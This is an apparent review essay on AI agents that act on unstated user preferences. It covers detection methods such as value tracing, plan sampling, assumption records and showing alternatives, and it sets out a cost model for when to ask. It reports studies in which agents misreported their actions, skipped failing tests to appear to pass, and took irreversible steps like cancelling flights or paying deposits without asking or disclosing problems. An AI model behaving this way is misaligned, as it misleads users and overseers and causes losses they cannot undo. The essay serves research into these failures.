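Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, provide the broadest picture of the failures users do notice. Their study, published in October 2026, covers 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026 and tilted towards coding. GPT-5.1 sorted the posts with a scheme called MANDATE, which has 23 categories in seven groups. A failure had to be something the agent did that departed from the user's expectations, so a task that was simply too hard for the agent didn't count. The model found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts:

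| Group | Share of instances | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions inaccurately (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Showing too much certainty (3.6%) |
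| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group's only category |
| Deceptive optimisation, such as skipping a failing test to "pass" it | 1.9% | The group's only category |

The autonomy group also includes taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%) and asking needlessly (1.2%). Users therefore complained about missing questions more than three times as often as about unnecessary ones. Agents may not make these mistakes in the same ratio, because people have more reason to post about a deleted file than about an extra question, and participants in Mittal and colleagues' user study rated needless questions among the least serious failures.

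The Reddit counts don't show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, and the ranking of the categories on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants in the user study had experienced each one. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found in a sample of 95 posts, though the labels it did assign were nearly always right.

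None of the 23 categories exactly matches a wrong assumption about preferences. The deposit would probably count as acting without asking. The choice of a steakhouse might count as a "planning failure" (1.8%), which covers plans that depart from reasonable expectations, or as too much certainty, which includes not flagging assumptions. But the classifier counted a failure only if the person posting had experienced or observed it, so the steakhouse would go uncounted if the manager never heard about the vegetarians.

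The user study, conducted in July and August 2026, included 73 frequent agent users, about three quarters of them in software engineering or research. The researchers first asked whether anything had gone wrong when an agent did a task for them. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories.

Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. Every category was recognised by at least one participant. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology, 13 said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Some people may say yes too readily when a scenario sounds familiar, but people clearly leave out many failures when asked an open question like "Did anything go wrong?" They may be even less likely to report a failure that involves a preference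 they never put into words, because they have no broken instruction to remember.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 categories, the more serious failures tended to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). They rated taking consequential steps without asking as both serious and hard to notice.

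These ratings are opinions about noticing failures, and nobody measured whether participants caught any. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and almost half of the 365 ratings came from people who had to imagine the failure. Participants may have judged some failures more serious because they expected to miss them.

People who said they had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who only found it plausible. But anyone who had experienced the failure without noticing it would have said they never had, so the first group is mostly people who noticed it.

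One participant no longer trusts the agent's summaries and reviews every code change before accepting it. Such a review would expose an extra edit or a false summary. But the changes show only what the agent did, so to spot a wrong assumption, the participant has to know that there was a choice to make.

Research on agents has a related gap. Mittal and colleagues searched each category for influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of active research. Of the 214 they found, only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and judged them against that user's expectations.

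### Users who let a wrong guess stand

Even a user who sees a wrong guess may not correct it. Tests of agents often miss this problem because the language model that simulates the user tends to be cooperative.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated users who are harder to work with but still realistic. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the simulated user's personality and kept the versions that made the agent fail more often. The user could be vague, slow or forgetful, but couldn't lie, change the goal or make the task impossible. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, average scores fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points.

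In Xie and colleagues' study, users sometimes let the agent's wrong inference stand, a behaviour they call "uncorrected assumptions". The user says nothing false and still wants the same result, but doesn't volunteer a correction. In the failures they analysed, the agent had often also accepted an unverified description of the situation when it could have checked.

One customer persona in the retail tasks took broad questions to be only about the item under discussion. This customer said yes when the agent asked whether that was everything, but mentioned the other changes when the agent went through a specific list of possible ones. Similarly, the manager might answer "No, that's all" to "Anything else I should know?" while thinking only about the time and place.

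In a coding task, the user wanted a function that describes the wind with words like "cold" and "breezy". The agent asked in one message about the units, the cut-offs for each word and the style of the phrase. The user replied that the units weren't specified and a simple phrase would do, but didn't mention the cut-offs. The agent made them up. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the hidden specification required "cold and gentle", but the function returned "freezing with a light breeze".

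With the benchmark's ordinary simulated user, the agent asked a similar question, received most of the cut-offs, followed up on the rest and wrote the correct function. So in the failed run, the information was available and the agent had noticed that it needed it, but it didn't ask again.

Hidden tests caught the invented cut-offs, but a person trying out the function would see a sensible English phrase and might well accept it. The agent did not mark the cut-offs as guesses, though it included a note in the code that it assumed Fahrenheit and miles per hour. A user who read that note could easily have thought the agent had disclosed everything it was unsure about.

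Xie and colleagues didn't treat a user's silence as consent. Their rules for the customer-service tasks counted it as normal behaviour when a customer failed to object to something the agent had never disclosed, or approved an action before hearing its terms. Human annotators reviewed 150 failed runs, drawn from five of the settings, in which the user's behaviour had passed an automated check. They judged that the user had kept the task valid in 148 and identified a mistake by the agent in 143.

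These experiments can't measure how often real people let a wrong guess stand, because the search deliberately selected personas that made agents fail. The results also depend heavily on which model plays the user. When two other models played the telecom support persona, the drop in scores shrank from about 25 points to less than 5. Still, on airline and retail tasks, the personas' conversations resembled those of real people more closely than the default simulated user's did. A benchmark in which the user reliably corrects the agent probably overstates how reliably a busy manager would do so.

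### When the user has no firm preference

In the cases so far, the user wanted something definite, but the manager may have no preference about noise when typing the request. If the agent books a loud restaurant and the manager later says the lively atmosphere was the best part of the evening, it is hard to tell whether the agent guessed well or the manager adapted to the result.

If the manager would have been just as happy somewhere quiet, nothing went wrong, and the noise level wasn't even a gap.

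The case is harder to judge if the manager had no preference beforehand but would have chosen a quiet restaurant after seeing both options. The agent didn't contradict an existing preference, but it acted before the manager could form one. A reasonable standard is what the manager would have chosen if shown the main alternatives before the agent committed to anything. By that standard, choosing the loud restaurant was a failure.

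This standard does not work if the manager's choice would change with the order or wording of the options. In that case the manager has no stable preference for the agent to miss, so calling the booking a failure seems too strong. The manager may still object that the agent made a decision they wanted to make themselves, but that is a complaint about authority. An agent could also help the manager form a preference before booking, for example by showing contrasting options.

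Some users have a preference but later become content with what they got instead. Philosophers call wishes that people adjust to the options open to them "adaptive preferences". A host who wanted a quiet dinner may decide afterwards that conversation didn't matter much. The booking still departed from what the host wanted when the agent made it, so it was a failure, though perhaps a minor one if the host is now content. The host's contentment also doesn't make up for the vegetarian guests having had little to eat.

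Users' ratings after a task are weak evidence that the agent guessed their preferences correctly. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious. These users may have adapted or learned how to recover, or the failures people experience may be milder than the ones they read about.

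Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) in which users often regretted that an agent had overstepped its authority, even when they rated the final output a success. A single satisfaction score would combine their opinion of the result with their opinion of how the agent produced it.

Researchers need to record what people want before showing them what the agent did, so they can tell whether the agent guessed well or people adapted to its choice. For people without a view, they could randomly assign some to a quiet restaurant and others to a loud one. If both groups ended up preferring quiet, the agent's choice didn't create that preference. But if each group preferred the restaurant it got, their satisfaction wouldn't show that the agent had guessed right.

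We can't settle this question with simulated users, because their preferences are fixed in a hidden specification from the start. They never discover a preference partway through a task or come to like a restaurant that didn't match their original preferences.

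## How can an unverified preference be detected?

Only the manager can tell whether the steakhouse was a *wrong* guess, but other people and programs can find out that it was a guess. They can look for choices the manager never stated or confirmed, then show them to the manager or hold the booking until someone settles them. There are at least seven ways to look:

| Method | What it examines | When it works |
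|---|---|---|
| Trace values to their sources | Each value in a tool call | Before the call, or afterwards from the log |
| Sample several plans | Differences between plans for one request | Before |
| Insert a contrary preference | Whether the plan changes | Before |
| Record assumptions | A list the agent has to write | Before, if the agent writes it first |
| Label the run with a second model | The record of what the agent did | Afterwards, though a reviewer can also check a plan |
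| Show the alternatives not taken | Other results the agent could have delivered | Afterwards, or just before a final step such as payment |
| Read the model's internal states | Activity inside the model as it processes the request | Before |

The timing matters most for steps like the deposit, because finding the guess afterwards won't get the $200 back.

### Tracing each value to its source

Every tool call contains values, and each value came from somewhere. A harness can trace them before it lets the call through:

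1. It lists the values that affect the result, such as the cuisine, the hour and the deposit.
2. It looks for each value in the user's words, documents, stored memories, tool results and default settings.
3. It marks any value it can't find as the model's own.
4. It checks whether the source settles the point for *this* task. A calendar entry about last year's steakhouse dinner doesn't.
5. It holds the call if an important value is still unsettled.

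*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how to record what agents do, recommends recording where each parameter in a tool call came from, which it calls argument provenance. The survey recommends this in addition to permissions for whole tools, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its parameters come from an untrusted source or the model generated them incorrectly. For example, a manager may be happy for an agent to use a booking tool but object to what the agent enters.

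Suppose the harness traces the values for the team dinner, and also has the agent plan the dinner ten times without booking anything. The results might look like this (the entropy column measures how much the ten plans disagree):

| Parameter | Value in the chosen plan | Source | Ten plans | Entropy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | Dinner | The request | 10 dinner | 0 bits | Stated |
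| Date | This Thursday | The request and a calendar entry for the dinner | 10 this week | 0 bits | Confirmed fact |
| Party size | 8 | The staff list | 10 for eight people | 0 bits | Fact, if the whole team is coming |
| Cuisine | Steakhouse | The model | 5 steakhouse, 3 Italian, 2 Lebanese | 1.49 bits | Unverified preference |
| Hour | 7 pm | The model | 7 at 7 pm, 3 at 8 pm | 0.88 bits | Unverified preference |
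| Price level | Mid-range | The model | 8 mid-range, 2 expensive | 0.72 bits | Unverified preference |
| Distance from the office | Up to 2 km | The search tool's default | 10 up to 2 km | 0 bits | Unverified preference |
| Deposit | Accept | The booking site for the amount, the model for the decision to accept | 10 accept | 0 bits | Unverified authority |
| Payment card | Company card | Saved payment details | 10 company card | 0 bits | Unverified authority |
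| Noise level | No field | None | Not visible | None | Missed |
| Guests' diets | No field | None | Not visible | None | Missed |

Tracing finds all six unverified values but misses the last two gaps, because the agent never turned them into parameters that could be traced. One of those gaps ruins the dinner, although the manager might remember the vegetarians if the harness asks about the cuisine.

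A match also shows only that a value appears in a source. If the manager had written "7 was too early last time", a simple program would trace the 7 pm booking to that message. If a value comes from the agent's summary of its own work, the harness has to trace it back to where it first appeared.

Wen and colleagues' count of untraced search words worked as a measure across many runs, but any single untraced word may just be a synonym.

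### Sampling the plan several times

If a request leaves a point open, the model may settle it differently each time. To use this, a harness has the agent plan the task several times without acting, groups the plans by their value for each parameter, and measures how much they vary. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of plans with value i. For the cuisine, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

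H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten plans agreed and 1.58 if three cuisines came up equally often, so 1.49 is close to the maximum for three options. The request didn't determine the cuisine, and the harness can detect this without any information about the manager.

Sampling misses the unverified assumption that the manager will agree to a deposit. All ten plans accept the deposit, so its entropy is 0 bits, the same as for the day, which the manager named. But the manager said nothing about a deposit. The model accepts it every time because people who book tables usually accept the restaurant's terms. The agreement among the plans is evidence of a strong learned prior, but it isn't evidence that the manager consents. Of the six parameters with zero entropy in the table, three are unverified, and tracing catches all three.

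Ten plans can also agree by chance. If the model makes a different choice in 5% of plans, all ten will still match about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* gets more variety by prompting the model with different plausible interpretations of the user's goal, one at a time, and having it choose a single next action for each. The model must copy values exactly from the interpretation or the conversation, and it must not invent identifiers, dates or quantities. This should keep made-up details from looking like real differences between interpretations. The method still depends on a person or model having listed the right interpretations.

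Methods that look for disagreement work only if a vague request produces several distinct interpretations. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) warns that coding models may instead produce only one, which would leave no disagreement to detect.

This also affects agents that use uncertainty to decide what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. If an agent estimated that uncertainty from the ten plans, a question about the cuisine could reduce it by up to 1.49 bits, and a question about the deposit wouldn't reduce it at all. The agent would never ask about the deposit, which is the part the manager can't undo.

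### Inserting a contrary preference

A more direct test is to add a preference the user might have and see whether the plan changes. The harness could add "Don't pay anything up front" to the request and have the agent plan the dinner ten more times. If the agent accepted the deposit in all ten original plans and in none of the new ones, accepting it depended on a guess about a preference the manager never stated, and sampling missed that guess.

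The comparison needs several plans for the original request and several for the changed one. If the cuisine varies between runs of the same request, a single switch from a steakhouse to an Italian restaurant is weak evidence that the change caused the switch.

If the plan doesn't change when the harness adds a preference, someone has to read the plan to find out why. Suppose the harness adds "Two guests are vegetarian" and the agent still picks the same restaurant. If the restaurant has plenty of meatless dishes, the original choice was safe whether or not any guests were vegetarian. If it's a steakhouse with few meatless dishes, the agent has ignored the new information, which is a different fault from assuming a preference without checking.

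The method's main weakness is that somebody has to think of a preference before testing for it. A developer who never considers diets won't insert a dietary preference. The method can also flag too many preferences, because almost any plan will change if you add a demanding enough one, such as dinner on a boat. It shows which preferences would change the plan, but the harness still has to estimate which ones the user is likely to have. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on agents, so its error rates are unknown.

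### Making the agent record its assumptions

An agent can also list its assumptions before it starts. This helps only if the harness requires the list before the first consequential step, links each entry to the decisions that rely on it, and lets the user change entries.

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that makes its assumptions explicit. Before it derives anything, the main model has to record how it interprets the problem, which definitions and conventions it will use, and where it expects the results to hold. Every later step lists the entries it depends on, so a researcher who disagrees with an entry can see which steps rely on it. A separate model then checks the whole record, including whether the main model overlooked an assumption.

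A similar record for the dinner would list the assumption "everyone eats meat" and link the search, the shortlist and the deposit to it. If the manager crossed out that assumption, the agent could identify which steps to redo. But as Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge, people can only examine an assumption once the system has written it down, and the system may not recognise that it made a choice.

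A separate tool can do the looking instead. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, built one for software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. It works before anyone builds the software, in six steps:

1. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, picks out words over which its attention is widely spread. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that a word is vague.
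2. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, works out what each word leaves unsaid and what could go wrong, and writes a question about it.
3. A classifier sorts the assumptions into six categories, such as performance, security and usability.
4. The large model suggests three to five possible answers.
5. A human analyst picks an answer, edits it or writes another.
6. The program puts the answer into the requirement.

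For example, "The system shall process user requests quickly" might become a requirement to respond within 200 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

Singh and colleagues tested the detection part on a collection of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, 15% of which they held back for testing. Precision is the share of reported assumptions that match a label, recall is the share of labels found, and F1 combines the two:

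| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of vague keywords | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adapted grammar-based checker | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Large model with a plain prompt | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| HiddenLens with a plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HiddenLens with worked examples of reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain over the plain model came from better prompts. The BERT step added only about three points.

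I would treat the 0.79 cautiously. The paper's introduction describes manual labelling, but its data section describes a script that used a language model to write the labels. The score may therefore mostly measure how well one model's list of assumptions matches another's. An answer also counts as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a label, so "under 200 milliseconds" could match "under two seconds". This matching is acceptable for checking whether a model finds a gap, but it would be too loose for checking whether the model fills it correctly.

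Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption as something absent from the text, but their tool's first step is to search the text for suspicious words. This step can miss an assumption about a deposit in "Book a restaurant for the team dinner on Thursday", because the request doesn't mention one. The tool also flags every word that scores above 60% of the highest score in its sentence, so it always flags at least one word, even when the sentence is complete.

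### Several methods on the same engineering tasks

Yang and Wang (November 2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tried several of these ideas on one set of topology optimisation tasks. In topology optimisation, a program calculates where to put material in a part so that the part is as stiff as possible for the amount used. An engineer writes a brief describing details such as the supports, loads and holes, and an agent turns the brief into an exact specification for the program.

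The test had 50 briefs. Forty were fully stated, seven left out something that would change the design, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse. The missing details included facts, such as the size of a load, and choices, such as how much material to use. A script with access to the intended specification answered the agent's questions.

These are the results for GPT-6.1-Sol:

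| What the agent could do | Right outcomes | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification from the text alone | 37 of 50 | 1 | Not allowed |
| Use tools to build and check it | 44 of 50 | 6 | Not allowed |
| Use tools and tag the source of each value | 42 of 50 | 8 | Not allowed |
| Use tools and ask questions | 50 of 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use tools and ask only about values it tagged as assumed | 47 of 50 | 3 | 6 |

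Tools made the agent more accurate, but it also produced six wrong specifications that looked finished, up from one without tools. This was partly because the agent with tools had instructions to fill in missing facts with assumptions, while the text-only agent could refuse. All six wrong specifications passed every automatic rule. One produced a part far more flexible than intended, and another left almost nothing to carry the load.

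Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six errors. Five were guesses about missing facts, and in the sixth the agent had added solid supports that a complete brief didn't request. But the agent asked 45 of its 59 questions on 26 of the complete briefs. Yang and Wang didn't check how many of these questions the briefs already answered, so some may have been reasonable. The perfect score is best read as an upper limit because real engineers would answer less reliably than the script, which could supply the missing facts even when none of the agent's suggested answers was right.

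The source tags covered all the errors but did little to single them out. In each of the eight wrong specifications, the agent had tagged something incorrect as "assumed". Not counting tags on material properties, it had also tagged something as "assumed" in 25 of the 39 correct specifications it delivered. An engineer who reviewed every specification tagged this way would have caught all eight errors by checking 33 of the 47.

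Free-text notes were no better. In the version with tools but no tags, the notes mentioned an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications and 19 of the 41 right ones. The agent's closing messages mentioned one every time, so a reader couldn't use them to decide which specifications to check.

Limiting questions to tagged values removed every question on the fully stated briefs, but three results were wrong again. In all three, the agent had tagged the faulty item as assumed and then didn't ask about it. Recording an assumption therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will check it. A harness could stop the agent from continuing until someone settles every important assumption, but Yang and Wang haven't tested that, and it could easily bring the unnecessary questions back.

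When Claude Opus 5.5 was free to ask about anything, it asked only seven questions and got 46 briefs right. When it could ask only about tagged values, it got 47 right, and its tags were more selective, marking only seven of its 44 correct specifications, excluding material properties. But two of its three errors in that condition also involved items it had tagged and not asked about. The third was a units mistake in a value it had tagged as *stated*, so an engineer who trusted the tags would have skipped it.

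Yang and Wang also used a program, rather than the agent, to trace numbers to the brief. It flagged any specification with a load or position that it couldn't derive from the brief's numbers by simple arithmetic. Across both models and all the main conditions, it flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and 11 of 332 right ones. It often missed an error because the agent had taken a number from the brief but used it for the wrong thing or in the wrong direction. Five of the 12 correct flags were partly luck, because the specification was wrong but the flagged values were right.

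Repeating the runs gives some indirect evidence about sampling. When the agent repeated all 50 briefs with tools and no questions, it failed the same six as before and two more. When it repeated 20 of the briefs with tags, the same seven failed both times. An agent can get a brief wrong in different ways, so this doesn't prove that it repeated the same guesses. But checking only whether its results were consistent would have revealed little, because most of its failures were repeated too.

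In another experiment, the researchers took 47 correct specifications and changed one thing at a time, for example by reversing a force or altering the amount of material. This resembles inserting a contrary preference, but it tested the automatic rules, not the agent. The rules caught 21 of 226 changes to what the engineer wanted, and none of the reversed forces. A developer could test the usual checks on the dinner the same way, by swapping the steakhouse for a Lebanese restaurant. If both restaurants pass, the checks don't cover cuisine.

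The study is small, and the same two authors wrote the briefs and judged the disputed results. The second author reviewed 41 of the disputed results without seeing the first author's verdicts, and the two agreed on 33. The exact scores could therefore shift by a few tasks, but the pattern in the tags is large enough that it would still be there.

### Labelling runs with a second model

A second model can read the record of a run and label whether the agent asked about a gap in the user's instructions, made an assumption, or missed the gap, as in Wen and colleagues' study. The last label is the most useful here because it marks guesses that the agent would leave out of its own list of assumptions.

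Song and colleagues label assumptions in a similar way. Their judge doesn't see which model produced a run, must cite evidence for each label, and labels every run three times to reduce random variation. Its rate of agreement with people is averaged over 23 kinds of behaviour, so agreement on assumptions may be higher or lower.

The labels are most reliable when somebody already knows what is missing, as Wen and colleagues did because they had removed the details themselves. In ordinary use, the second model also has to find the gap, and it may have the same learned prior as the agent. If both treat a steakhouse as a normal place for a team dinner, the second model could label the run as having no gap.

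A run can't be fully labeled until it is complete, so this method is mainly useful for comparing agents and finding habits to fix. A reviewer can also check a plan before the agent carries it out. Yang and Wang tried this by giving another model the brief and three pictures of the specification. GPT-6.1-Sol had made no errors. Four of Claude Opus 5.5's specifications were wrong, and the review led to a correction in one of them without introducing new errors. Two of the other errors were units mistakes, which don't show up in a picture.

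### Showing the alternatives not taken

A manager who sees only a confirmation for a steakhouse might not think to ask about the menu. If the manager sees that the steakhouse has one meatless dish and a Lebanese restaurant has ten, they may remember that some of the diners are vegetarian. Comparing options can reveal an overlooked preference even when the booking form has no field for it.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) proposes that agents finish the task and then show the user the other paths they could have taken. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and returns the resident price. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds that it matches, and learns about the surcharge for non-residents only on arrival. Showing the prices for both residents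 and non-residents would have revealed the assumption without interrupting the search.

An experiment tested the effect on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each participant considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses of the data, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result.

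The researchers asked what participants believed before and after, and calculated how far they had moved towards the result on the screen:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means that a participant ignored the result, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. When participants saw several analyses on the screen, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.41. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

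Participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 of them what they would try next, only six named a specific different variable or statistical model. This is probably the best argument for this method, because a user who sees only one result can't be expected to think of the others.

Reading several analyses took participants more than two minutes longer, and on nine-point scales they rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the display 0.41 points harder to deal with. Nine analyses seemed to help a little more than three and to require more effort, but the uncertainty is too large to settle that comparison. About two thirds of participants preferred the version with several paths.

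The experiment made a single result look especially risky by always choosing an extreme one, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the agent's choice were typical. Human analysts also wrote all the paths, whereas an agent would have to find the alternatives itself. An agent that always accepts deposits might never include a restaurant that doesn't require one. The study measured how much people relied on a result, so it doesn't show that they can spot a conflict with their own preferences.

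An agent can show alternatives after it finishes a data analysis, because anyone can run the analysis again, but it has to show them before it pays a non-refundable deposit. It could search and compare first, show the manager three restaurants, and pay only after the manager chooses. The teacher in the example also had a chance to choose before payment, because the agent returned the price before it bought the tickets.

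For questions that need only a written answer, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) suggests giving several answers at once, each with the interpretation it is based on. The user can then see which interpretation applies without another round of questions.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers look for signs of uncertainty inside a model by recording its internal activity as it processes questions, then training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones based on that activity. If the probe works on new questions, a harness could run it on each request and flag ambiguous ones before the agent acts.

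In their work on question ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues found the relevant neurons this way, then changed the neurons' activity to test whether the model's behaviour changed too.

Ambiguity may be easier to detect than a missing preference. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) tested four language models on invented words. Some words had two separate meanings, as "bank" does, and others had one general meaning that covered more specific ones, as "restaurant" covers "steakhouse". Adding a word that picked out one of the separate meanings shifted the model's internal activity, especially in the middle layers, while making a general word more specific hardly changed it.

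One possible explanation is that the general and specific words are too similar for the method to separate. Another is that the model may leave a general word unspecified when the detail doesn't affect what it writes next. Either way, a probe might detect that "Thursday" could mean two dates but not that "restaurant" leaves the cuisine open.

The work from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports using probes to study ambiguous wording, but not yet to detect unverified preferences in agents. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which developers of commercial models have and their customers generally don't.

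## When should an agent ask, state its assumption or proceed?

Tracing the plan for the team dinner revealed six unverified values. If the agent asked the manager about all of them, delegating the booking would save the manager little work. Whether the agent should ask about a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble the question would cause.

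### Weighing a guess against a question

Let p be the probability that a guess is right, so that it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, somebody notices in time with probability d, and the repair costs r. Otherwise the loss becomes final and costs L. On average, then, the agent can expect to lose this much by going ahead:

expected cost of proceeding = (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

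An agent should ask when the expected harm from acting on an unverified assumption outweighs the burden of asking, including the interruption and any delay while it waits for a reply.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that everyone on the team eats meat, and the steakhouse will hold a table for an hour before charging the deposit. If the manager objects within the hour, finding another restaurant takes $5 worth of time. After that, a wrong guess costs $200, whether the manager cancels and loses the deposit or the vegetarians have a miserable dinner. Treating those two outcomes as equally bad is a simplification. A question takes up $6 worth of the manager's time and concentration.

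If the manager is following the agent's work and has a 90% chance of noticing the problem, the expected cost of proceeding is

0.2 × (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $200) = $4.90

That is less than $6, so the agent should go ahead. If the manager is in meetings all afternoon and has only a 10% chance of noticing, it is

0.2 × (0.1 × $5 + 0.9 × $200) = $36.10

and the agent should ask. The guess is equally good in both cases. With these costs, the agent should ask whenever the chance of noticing is below about 87%. Put another way, being 76% sure is enough to proceed when the manager is watching, but the agent needs to be about 97% sure when the manager isn't.

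Nearly all of the $36.10 comes from errors that nobody notices in time. As the earlier reward calculation showed, guessing looks attractive when the grader misses wrong guesses, but those are the guesses that cost the user the most.

The formula assumes that a question always settles the matter, but users sometimes answer carelessly. If asking settles it only half the time, asking the busy manager costs $6 plus half of $36.10, or $24.05, which is still much cheaper than guessing.

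### What a stated assumption is worth

Telling the manager "I have assumed that everyone eats meat" doesn't make the guess any likelier to be right or the deposit any smaller. It helps by raising d, and only if the manager reads it before the loss is final. Take the busy manager again, and suppose that anyone who reads the message corrects the mistake:

| Chance that the manager reads the message within the hour | Chance of noticing in time | Expected cost of proceeding |
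|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $36.10 |
| 50% | 55% | $18.55 |
| 90% | 91% | $4.51 |

If we ignore the few seconds it takes to read the assumption, stating it is better than asking only if the user has more than about an 86% chance of reading it in time. The top row also applies to an agent that states the assumption in the last line of its confirmation, after it has paid.

The agent can improve these odds by giving the manager longer to object. If it chooses a restaurant with free cancellation until Wednesday evening, and the manager has a 95% chance of reading the message by then, the expected cost falls to $2.76, less than half the cost of asking.

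That saving depends on the agent telling the user, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will. The researchers gave agents tasks like cancelling a flight reservation when a second reservation fitted the same description. When they made the action reversible for 13 of the agents, those that had been holding back acted more often. Twelve agents acted when the count in the search result included a second match, and 11 of those told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so users would often have had no reason to undo the action.

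### A calendar assistant from 1999

Researchers were studying when software should guess and when it should ask long before language models could act as agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, lists 12 principles for software that shares work with its user, and several apply to this choice. The software should ask about important uncertainties, but take into account that needless questions bother people. It should limit the harm done by its poor guesses, and when unsure it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly.

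Horvitz applied them in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each combination of response and user intention a value between 0 and 1 and had the program choose the response with the highest expected value. These numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern he describes:

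| Response | User wants to schedule something | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants help is P, asking is worth 0.8P + 0.6(1 − P) and doing nothing is worth 0.4P + 0.8(1 − P). The two are equal at P = 1/3. The same calculation for asking and acting gives P = 2/3. With these values, the program should do nothing when P is below 1/3, ask when P is between 1/3 and 2/3, and act when P is above 2/3.

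The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting is higher. It is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when help doesn't come. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves. That option would suit agents too, since some managers mind interruptions more than others.

Horvitz's calculation has no separate term for whether the user notices an error in time. That omission mattered little for LookOut, which displayed its guesses in an appointment form for the user to edit and save. When it couldn't work out a particular day, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. In the dinner example, the equivalent would be sending the manager a shortlist of restaurants. The manager could correct a wrong guess much more easily at that stage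 than after the agent had paid a deposit at a steakhouse.

LookOut's probability was also easier to estimate. The system handled one kind of goal, started from about 1,000 example messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and kept learning from what its user did next. An agent choosing a restaurant for a new team has nothing comparable to learn from.

### When the estimates are wrong

If the agent estimates that it is 98% likely to be right when the true figure is 80%, it will calculate an expected cost of $3.61 for booking without asking the busy manager, and go ahead. The real expected cost is $36.10. An agent that never notices the gap behaves as if p were 1, so it always treats the expected cost of proceeding as zero. The calculation can therefore only help with gaps that the agent or the harness has found. This is a serious limitation, because Su and Cardie's models were barely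 better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

Agents don't always lower their confidence when the evidence tells them to, either. Zhao and colleagues gave 36 models instructions such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and varied what the search tool returned. The action was irreversible, and the system prompt described only the agent's role. On average, these models acted as follows:

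| What the search returned | Runs in which the agent acted |
|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% |
| One record and a count showing that two matched | 54% |
| Both matching records | 20% |

When two reservations fit equally well, the agent has a 50% chance of picking the right one. That is too low to justify cancelling somebody's flight, yet the models acted on similar odds in over half of the runs where they saw one record and a count.

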